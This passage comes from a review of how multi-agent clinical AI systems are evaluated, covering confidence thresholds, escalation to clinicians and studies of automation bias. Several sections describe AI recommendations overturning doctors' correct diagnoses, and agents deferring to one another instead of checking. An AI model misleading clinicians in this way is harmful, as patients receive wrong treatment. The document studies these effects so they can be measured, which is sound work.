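Hedging language was more useful in the reasoning trace, with an AUROC of 0.792, than in the short diagnosis. The researchers scored it as 1 − h/(k + 1), where h is the number of hedging words and k is the total number of words. "Heart failure" scores 1, while "heart failure, with pneumonia unlikely" scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The second phrase scores lower even though it is no less certain about heart failure, because the formula counts hedging words regardless of which claim they qualify. The density of medical terms in the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.426, slightly worse than chance, so a trace full of medical vocabulary is no reason to trust the answer.

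The researchers then kept only the cases with an agreement score of at least 0.90:

| Group | Cases | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept (49.4%) | 272 | 269 | 3 | 98.9% |
| Escalated (50.6%) | 279 | 230 | 49 | 82.4% |
| All | 551 | 499 | 52 | 90.6% |

The threshold sent 279 cases to a clinician, including 49 of the 52 errors. A random selection of the same size would have included about 26 errors. The clinician would review nearly six cases for every error found. Some of the 230 correct diagnoses sent for review may have scored low only because their wording varied between runs. Token probability was a weaker filter. At its strictest threshold, it kept 22.5% of cases with an accuracy of 97.6%, so it also missed about three errors, but among fewer than half as many patients.

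The table counts each patient's case once, rather than counting every run. The overall accuracy of 90.6% is higher than the 88.4% that the same agent averaged on single runs, so the verdict on each case probably combines its five runs, perhaps by majority. How the runs are combined hardly affects the kept cases, where they nearly always agree, but it could change how many of the escalated cases count as errors.

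The 98.9% figure is uncertain. With three errors in 272 cases, the true error rate could be from about 0.4% to 3%. The automatic grader disagreed with physicians on 7.7% of the cases they reviewed, so a few grading mistakes could double the number of errors or reduce it to zero. The researchers calculated results for a range of thresholds on the same 551 cases and did not test the 0.90 threshold on separate patients.

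More runs make the filter stricter. With three runs, the system kept 51.7% of cases and made seven errors on them. With ten runs, it kept 46.3% and made one error. Computing rises in proportion to the number of runs, so five runs use about five times as many tokens as one.

### When the evidence disappears

A useful confidence score should fall when the system has less information. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the complaint and history from the simulated patient's instructions, so the simulated patient had to invent symptoms. The physician agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and agreement across runs also fell sharply. Token probability and the hedging score changed much less. In the pneumonia cases, both rose while accuracy fell, and both stayed above 0.90. A hospital that monitored only those two scores could miss a serious loss of information.

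Agreement across runs can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. The researchers also tested Qwen-3.5 on VivaBench, a set of 990 difficult cases from published reports. A threshold of 0.85 kept 317 cases (32.0%) with an accuracy of 89.9%, or about 32 errors. In one case, the agent diagnosed multiple myeloma in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland, and more runs would probably have produced the same answer. Physicians who reviewed ten of these errors concluded that the agent had sometimes settled on a familiar explanation and overlooked the evidence against it.

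Some consistent "errors" were due to inaccurate labels in the reference standard. One patient in the main test was labeled as having diverticulitis, but the agent repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of small pouches of fat on the bowel. The radiology report supported the agent's diagnosis. The coding system had no code for epiploic appendagitis, so the coders had used the nearest one.

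### HetMedAgent's escalation score

HetMedAgent, the system with separate ECG and echocardiogram agents, needs only one run per case because it compares its agents with one another. Wang and colleagues average three measures:

escalation score = (confidence gap + specialist conflict + step dissimilarity) / 3

- The confidence gap is 1 minus the highest confidence of any specialist agent.
- Specialist conflict is the average of the conflict scores that the system also uses in its fusion weights.
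- Step dissimilarity is 1 minus the average similarity between each step of the written reasoning and the next.

The system escalates a case if the score is above 0.5. Unlike the agreement score, a high value here means doubt.

Using only the highest confidence can hide a specialist agent's low confidence. Suppose the breathless man's echocardiogram agent has a confidence of 0.95 and his ECG agent 0.81. The confidence gap is 0.05, and it stays the same if a poor tracing lowers the ECG agent's confidence to 0.30. With a conflict of 0.28, about the average in the heart tests, and a step dissimilarity of 0.30, the escalation score is 0.21 in both cases. Using the lowest confidence would double the second score to 0.43, which is still below the threshold.

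One confident specialist therefore makes escalation very unlikely. With a confidence gap of 0.05 and a conflict of 0.28, the score can exceed 0.5 only if the average similarity between consecutive steps is below −0.17, which would be unusual for sentences about the same patient.

Step dissimilarity doesn't measure whether the steps are true. "He has atrial fibrillation", "Atrial fibrillation raises his risk of stroke" and "His stroke risk from atrial fibrillation calls for a blood thinner" are closely related sentences, so they would score as coherent even if the patient's heart rhythm is normal. A sound argument that moves from swollen ankles to kidney function to a drug's dose could score worse, because each step introduces a new subject.

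With the fixed threshold, the system escalated 114 of the 613 heart cases (18.6%). With a threshold that adjusted itself during the test, it escalated 97 (15.8%). The F1 scores below are for the adjusting threshold:

| Prediction | All cases, no escalation | Kept cases | Escalated cases, before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 0.844 | 0.890 | 0.543 |
| Cause | 0.757 | 0.818 | 0.479 |
| Long stay | 0.719 | 0.783 | 0.463 |

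The system did much worse on the cases it escalated, as expected if the escalation score is useful. But F1 also falls when fewer patients in a group have the outcome, so sensitivity and specificity for each group would make the comparison clearer.

The published ablation can't establish how much each measure contributed. Without the confidence gap, the admission F1 scores are 0.822 for kept cases and 0.608 for escalated ones, both below the 0.844 for all cases. If the predictions stayed the same, this is impossible with an ordinary F1, because the F1 of a whole set must lie between the F1 scores of its two parts.

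No clinician took part in the test. Wang and colleagues used the correct labels in place of a clinician's verdicts, so the results show which cases the system would refer to a clinician, but not how many errors the clinician would correct.

The adjusting threshold also has a weakness. It rises by 0.001 when the clinician accepts an escalated recommendation and falls by 0.001 when the clinician changes one. If the clinician changes a proportion p of them, the average movement per case is:

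0.001 × (1 − 2p)

The escalation threshold tends to rise whenever the clinician changes fewer than half of the escalated recommendations, so the system would gradually escalate fewer cases even if 40% of those recommendations were wrong. Errors in cases the system doesn't escalate would never lower the threshold, because no clinician sees them.

### Counting the clinician's errors too

Clinicians also make mistakes on the cases they receive. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, include those mistakes in their calculation of how reliable the combined arrangement is:

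reliability = share kept × accuracy on kept cases + share escalated × clinician's accuracy

The researchers applied this method, called READY, to the 750 audit cases in CliniCARE-Bench. Each of the 16 systems had already completed its audits and stated a confidence for each verdict. READY keeps verdicts whose stated confidence reaches a threshold and sends the others to a clinician. The researchers chose each system's threshold on 375 cases and tested it on the other 375. No clinician reviewed the escalated audits, so the researchers assumed a clinician would get 90% of them right.

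For Claude Sonnet 5, the rule kept 264 of the 375 test audits, about 221 of them correct, and escalated 111:

(221 + 0.9 × 111) / 375 ≈ 0.856

The method can separate systems that look equal on a leaderboard. The target here was a reliability of 76%:

| | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, on the first 375 cases | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Share escalated in the test | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy on kept cases | 84% | 78% |
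| Reliability with the assumed clinician | 85.6% | 82.8% |

Sonnet 5 needs less review because its stated confidence better distinguishes its right verdicts from its wrong ones. However, about 43 of its 264 kept audits were wrong, so meeting a 76% target does not show that the kept cases are safe without review.

A system also needs enough different confidence values to divide its cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five in the first 375 cases, and the only threshold that met the target was one that escalated every case to the assumed clinician.

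The assumed accuracy of clinicians also limits the result. If clinicians get 90% of escalated cases right and the system is less accurate on the cases it keeps, no threshold can bring the combined reliability above 90%. The assumed accuracy may also be too high, because a good confidence signal sends clinicians the harder cases.

### Setting a threshold and checking it again

A threshold that works well on the cases used to choose it usually does somewhat worse on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues therefore chose thresholds that beat the target reliability by five percentage points on the first set of cases. They accepted a threshold only if the lower end of its confidence interval on a second set met the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds passed with this margin and only 46% without it. For a 76% target, GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2% but failed because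 the lower end of its interval was 72.5%.

A hospital can follow a similar procedure:

1. Decide in advance what counts as an error, how repeated runs become one verdict, and how many errors are tolerable among the kept cases. A target for combined reliability alone can hide a poor result in that group.
2. Choose the threshold on one group of patients, with a margin for safety.
3. Freeze it and test it on different patients, using the lower end of the confidence interval to decide whether it passes.
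4. Report the results by age and disease. Zhang and colleagues found lower accuracy in older patients, so one threshold may not be equally safe for everyone.
5. Once the system is in use, have clinicians review a random sample of the kept cases. Otherwise the hospital will learn only about errors in the escalated ones.

The threshold is specific to the whole configuration, including components that seem unimportant. When Zhang and colleagues replaced only the model that compares the wording of diagnoses, the share of cases kept at a threshold of 0.85 rose from 62.6% to 73.9%, but accuracy did not improve.

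How much the hospital must repeat depends on what changed. Chatrath and colleagues recommend recalculating from the saved runs if the hospital revises only its target or its estimate of clinicians' accuracy. If it revises the scoring rules, it can rescore those runs as long as they contain everything needed to apply the new rules. If the model, its tools or the patient population changes, the hospital has to run the cases again and repeat the qualification test. If the old threshold then fails, the hospital needs a new one and another group of unseen patients to test it on.

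## Measuring what the system does to clinicians' decisions

Escalation protects patients only if the clinician who receives the case decides well. READY assumed that clinicians would get 90% of escalated cases right, but a doctor who has read a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis may do worse than one who starts from the record alone. Evaluators have to test clinicians and the system together to measure this effect.

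### Five study designs

| Design | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | Clinicians read the system's output and rate it | A doctor can like a recommendation that is wrong |
| Same reader, with and without the system | Each doctor decides alone, reads the output and decides again | A second look can change a decision even without the system |
| Randomised order or assignment | Chance decides which cases or doctors get the system, or which condition comes first | Doctors usually work on prepared cases, with no patient waiting |
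| Silent running | The system processes live patients, but the doctors treating them don't see its output | It can't show how the output affects doctors |
| Prospective trial with patient outcomes | Chance decides which patients, doctors or wards get the system, and researchers count deaths, strokes or bleeds | It is slow and needs many patients |

The designs are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. Silent running is a stronger test of the system than a reader study because it uses live records, which have gaps and results that arrive late, but it doesn't measure anything about clinicians. A hospital needs both kinds of study before it starts a trial.

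Outcome trials are large because serious harm is fairly rare. Suppose 3% of patients on a ward have a serious bleed and the system would lower that to 2%. A trial would need about 3,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It may also have to randomise whole wards, since using the system for one patient may change how a doctor treats the next, even if that patient is in the comparison group.

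Randomised trials can show that a model's own score is a poor guide to how much it helps clinicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The median reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Cerebra's six-clinician cross-over study, by contrast, found a large gain, so neither result can replace a test of another system.

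### Decisions corrected and decisions overturned

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 patients alone, then reads the system's recommendation and trace for each one and decides again:

| | Right after reading | Wrong after reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Wrong at first | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, but the system has talked the doctor out of four correct diagnoses. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, define two rates that keep these effects apart:

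correction rate = wrong decisions corrected / decisions wrong at first = 12/30 = 0.40

misleading rate = right decisions overturned / decisions right at first = 4/70 ≈ 0.06

The breathless man could be one of the four. His doctor correctly reads the ECG as a normal rhythm with premature beats, then accepts the system's claim of atrial fibrillation and prescribes a blood thinner. An evaluator should review every overturned decision to judge how much harm it could do.

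A system with the same two rates can help one doctor and hurt another. A senior doctor who starts with 90 of 100 diagnoses right would correct 4 of the 10 wrong ones and lose about 5 of the 90 right ones, ending at 89%. Huang and colleagues summarise the effect by subtracting the misleading rate from the correction rate, which gives a benefit of 34 points for both doctors. The raw counts are safer because they show that the senior doctor got slightly worse.

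In their own study, Huang and colleagues used 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders to test a single agent, PULSE, which combines a medical language model with a literature search. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case, read PULSE's output and diagnosed it again. They got 34.6% right on average at first, and their individual scores afterwards ranged from 47.6% to 56.1%. Huang and colleagues write that physicians rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, but their figures imply that one specialist did so in at least 8 of 29 cases, or 28%. This specialist started with 29 right and corrected 25 of the 53 wrong ones. That would have given 54 right if none had been lost, but the specialist finished with at most 46.

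Another six doctors saw PULSE's output from the start and scored between 45.1% and 62.2%. They agreed with PULSE less often than the first group did. Because they recorded no diagnosis before seeing the output, nobody can count how many correct diagnoses PULSE overturned. To measure the misleading rate, an evaluator has to have doctors record a diagnosis first, even if the hospital plans to show the output immediately.

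An evaluation needs to measure separately how long clinicians take from opening the case to making the final decision, including any time spent reading the trace. In the 2024 trial, physicians with the model averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it averaged 565, a difference that again may be due to chance.

### Planting errors for clinicians to find

The measure closest to auditability is the share of planted errors that clinicians catch. The evaluator inserts a false finding, as in the earlier test of the synthesis step, and shows some clinicians only the recommendation and others the trace as well. The evaluator also has to include sound recommendations, because otherwise a clinician who distrusts everything would get a perfect score.

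Clinicians can do very badly when an AI system gives them wrong suggestions without a reasoning trace. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, and very experienced ones 45.5%, compared with about 80% for both groups when it was correct. The test was harsher than using most working systems would be, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong.

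Errors in AI suggestions can still mislead doctors who have been trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% of them did. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors had significantly lower reasoning scores than those who got suggestions without them. The trial took place in Pakistan in mid-2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

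### Twelve physicians and 161 stroke patients

One of the more substantial tests of a multi-agent system with clinicians concerns ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to part of the brain. Doctors can dissolve the clot with a drug, remove it with a catheter, or give standard medical treatment. They must choose quickly, and the wrong choice can cause a bleed or leave a treatable clot in place.

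Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, built a pipeline of three agents. One summarises the case, one reasons through four steps taken from guidelines, and one restricts the answer to the three treatments or "not an ischaemic stroke". The accuracy ranges below cover several representative models:

| Cases | Number | Model alone | With the agents |
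|---|---|---|---|
| Past patients, first hospital | 1,055 | 54.6–73.7% | 68.7–85.1% |
| Past patients, second hospital | 721 | 58.7–69.8% | 67.1–81.3% |
| Difficult published case reports | 144 | 50.7–64.6% | 66.7–75.0% |

They enrolled a further 161 patients prospectively at the first hospital for the physician study.

Some of the gain has little to do with using multiple agents. The single models wrote free text that an automated grader had to interpret, while the agents chose from four options. When the researchers tested the parts separately, the fixed options added 3.8 percentage points and the guideline steps 6.3, but the summary added only 0.6. A single prompt containing the options and the steps might do nearly as well. For classifying the cause of the stroke, the fixed options lowered accuracy by 5.1 points and the summary raised it by 4.1.

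The agents also made the written output safer. Averaged over the models, the share of cases with at least one omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%, and the share with at least one hallucination (an invented statement) fell from 33.6% to 20.6%. Even with the best model, DeepSeek-R1, 14.7% of cases still had an omission and 10.9% had a hallucination.

In the physician study, 12 doctors from four Chinese cities and provinces chose treatments with and without DeepSeek-R1's recommendation and reasoning. They saw the system's output for randomly selected patients, and the reference standard was the final decision of the hospital's multidisciplinary team.

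| Physicians | Right without the system | Right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Junior, not stroke specialists | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| Junior stroke specialists | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Senior, not stroke specialists | 66.7% | 85.0% |
| All twelve | 73.1% | 88.6% |

The two experts improved so little that it could have been chance, which is expected because they already make few mistakes. The three less expert groups performed almost equally well with the system. But in the mammogram experiment, less experienced readers followed wrong suggestions most often. Junior doctors who rely heavily on the system therefore benefit most from its correct suggestions but are also least protected from its errors.

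The study doesn't show whether that happened. It compares each physician's results in the two conditions, but on different patients. No physician judged the same patient before and after seeing the output, so the study can't give a correction rate or a misleading rate. The main results also don't separate out the patients for whom the recommendation was wrong.

Overall accuracy is a crude measure for this task. About 70% of the 161 patients received standard medical treatment, so a doctor who always chose it would have scored about 70%, better than the three unaided groups in the table. An evaluator should report missed and unnecessary clot treatments separately.

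The number of decisions is also unclear. According to the methods section, a single physician judged each case once, which would give 161 decisions. The odds of a correct decision were 2.86 times as high with the system. With 161 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio would be roughly 1.2 to 6.7, but the published interval is 2.27 to 3.60. An interval that narrow would take about 2,000 decisions, close to the 1,932 that 12 physicians would make if each judged all 161 patients. The system probably helped whichever number is right, but the size of the benefit is much less certain if there were only 161 decisions.

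Yan, Zhang and colleagues used written cases rather than a live emergency room, and excluded patients with incomplete information or a competing emergency. They did not measure patient outcomes or time to decision, which matters in stroke care because a more accurate answer that arrives ten minutes later could leave the patient worse off.

### Vivaldi in the emergency department

*A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of Vivaldi, a team of agents that explains changes in vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. A triage agent calculates safety scores, a doctor agent forms hypotheses, a consultant agent criticises them, a coding agent runs calculations and draws charts, and a final agent writes the explanation. The pilot used stored records of emergency visits because European regulation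 ruled out live use. Six clinicians, mostly emergency and internal medicine specialists, wrote 109 anonymous reviews of explanations from five models, each run both alone and as the team of agents.

With the agents, clinicians' ratings rose for some models and fell for others. For GPT 5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and MedGemma, which the researchers class as non-thinking models, the rating for relevance to the patient rose from 87.0 to 97.4 on a 100-point scale, and trust rose from 90.7 to 93.6. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, which reason at length before answering, relevance fell from 95.5 to 81.0 and trust from 90.9 to 83.3. Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that imposing a division of labour interferes with models that already reason well.

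These differences are rough. The published scores are consistent with 7 to 13 reviews for each version of each model, so one clinician changing a "yes" to "partially" would move a model's score by 4 to 7 points.

The results for particular tasks follow a clearer pattern:

| Task | Gemini and Claude alone | With agents | Other three models alone | With agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency level (F1, out of 100) | 61.0 | 64.6 | 40.7 | 65.4 |
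| qSOFA, a sepsis risk score (F1) | 63.6 | 100 | 48.1 | 100 |
| Mean blood pressure (average error) | 11.8 | 0 | 9.7 | 0 |
| Pain score (average error) | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Length of stay (average error) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The perfect results come from ordinary code that applies a formula to the vital signs. A single model with the same calculator would presumably match them. No formula exists for pain or length of stay, and the agents mostly made those estimates worse. Urgency falls between these two cases. Adding agents raised the share of patients in the most urgent category that the models recognised from 0% to 30%, which is still nowhere near safe.

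The agents took 5 to 14 times as long as a single model. GPT 5.2 averaged 478 seconds (about eight minutes), partly because its code kept failing on symbols such as "≤" that the programming language doesn't accept. Clinicians found Claude's team more useful than Claude alone but its charts harder to read, while Llama's team improved neither usefulness nor readability. These ratings are opinions, and the pilot did not test whether anyone would have treated a patient differently.

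### What clinicians want to see first

Long explanations can lead clinicians to reject a model's reasoning, and a team of agents produces even more text than a single model. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 315 cases and rejected the reasoning of a model with visible search and calculation tools in 50 of them. The most common reason, given in 21 of the 50, was that the trace was circular, wordy and took too long to read.

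*CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with separate agents for depression, anxiety, stress and sleep. The agents read phone and activity data and questionnaires, and estimate how a patient will be in two weeks. One of the 12 psychiatrists the researchers interviewed said, "There simply is not time to read through lengthy text." The system's dashboard opens with the patient's current state, recent changes, the main evidence and points for follow-up. Clinicians can click to see each agent's assessment and the later revisions.

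Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Within the MDT Room*, heard a similar complaint from eight clinicians who tried a team of agents on rare diseases. The clinicians couldn't tell which evidence supported which diagnosis, and by the time they noticed a misread test, the agents had already built further suggestions on it. The researchers' interface, MDTRoom, replaces the transcript with three panels:

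- the patient's data, with a coloured badge on each item for every agent that used it
- a card for each agent in each round, with its current diagnosis and whether it has changed
- a list of unresolved and resolved conflicts, each linked to the disputed evidence

A clinician can also send a correction to one agent without restarting the discussion.

Twelve participants tried MDTRoom on one case and a plain transcript on another, with the order balanced across participants. They rated MDTRoom 5.58 out of 7 for helping them understand conflicts, against 3.25 for the transcript, and their ratings of mental effort fell from 5.42 with the transcript to 3.83 with MDTRoom. Confidence in the diagnosis barely changed (5.67 against 5.42). The participants' average age was about 27, and some had only one to three years of experience, so senior specialists might respond differently.

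The participants read the discussion out of order. Nine first judged the highlighted patient data themselves, then looked at the agents' interpretations. Seven arrived with a diagnosis in mind and opened the cards of agents that agreed or disagreed with it. Four read the final conclusion first, then went back to the round where an agent had changed its view. Kuai and colleagues asked for a working diagnosis in every session but report only ratings, so it is unclear whether any of these approaches led to better diagnoses.

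In CHORAL's evaluation, 22 psychiatry clinicians reviewed four prepared cases, two from CHORAL and two from a single agent given the same data. CHORAL scored higher for revealing alternative interpretations (5.41 against 4.25 out of 7) and for giving clinicians grounds to challenge the conclusion (5.07 against 4.45). It did no better on the amount and organisation of information (4.50 against 4.70), despite its dashboard. Clinicians preferred to use CHORAL before a visit, and one wanted to see only "where they disagreed, what changed, and what is still unresolved."

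### Visible reasoning and visible agreement

Supporters of open traces argue that a clinician can't catch an error without seeing where it came from. The two interface studies partly support this. Six MDTRoom participants noticed unusual findings because the agents disagreed about them, and one of CHORAL's clinicians went back to the patient's data to decide between two interpretations. But these are reports of feeling better able to check, and neither study counted how many errors clinicians caught.

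Yan, Fang and colleagues come closer, because they compared physicians' preferences with the correct answers. Physicians ranked three models' answers to each case. The version of OpenAI's o3 with visible tools came first on 105 of the 110 cases it got right (95%) and 49 of the 205 it got wrong (24%). The same model without tools came first on only about half of the cases it got right and 27% of those it got wrong. Physicians' first choices therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better when the model's tool use was visible. However, the ranking both exaggerates and obscures trust, because one answer had to come first even when all three were bad. The two versions also gave different answers, so the difference in rankings can't be attributed to the visible trace alone.

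Conversely, a display of several agents checking one another could reassure clinicians who haven't checked anything themselves. One of CHORAL's clinicians said they probably wouldn't read every exchange, but that "just knowing that the final answer was checked from several angles" made them more comfortable. CHORAL's agents all run on one model, and Koh and colleagues warn that agreement among them is not independent confirmation. The comfort was also poorly founded because CHORAL was right 29% of the time when it warned that a patient who was currently well would get worse. Zhu and colleagues found authority bias in more than a quarter of the cases they audited, so agreement may reflect deference to one agent instead of checking.

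Research on single models is another reason for caution. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Neither finding concerns agreement among agents, so this evidence is also indirect.

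The two positions are compatible because showing conflicts helps clinicians see where to look, while a line reading "all three specialists agree" suggests they don't need to look. On present evidence, an interface should show conflicts and links to the record first. If the agents share a model, the interface should disclose that wherever it mentions agreement.

A planted-error experiment could test this. Clinicians would review the same cases in one of three randomly assigned versions: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with its evidence, or the recommendation and evidence with a statement that all the agents agree. Suppose they catch 40% of the planted errors with the recommendation alone, 60% when they also see the evidence, and 45% when the statement of agreement is added. If they reject sound recommendations equally often in every version, the evidence helps clinicians catch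 errors and the statement of agreement cancels most of that benefit.
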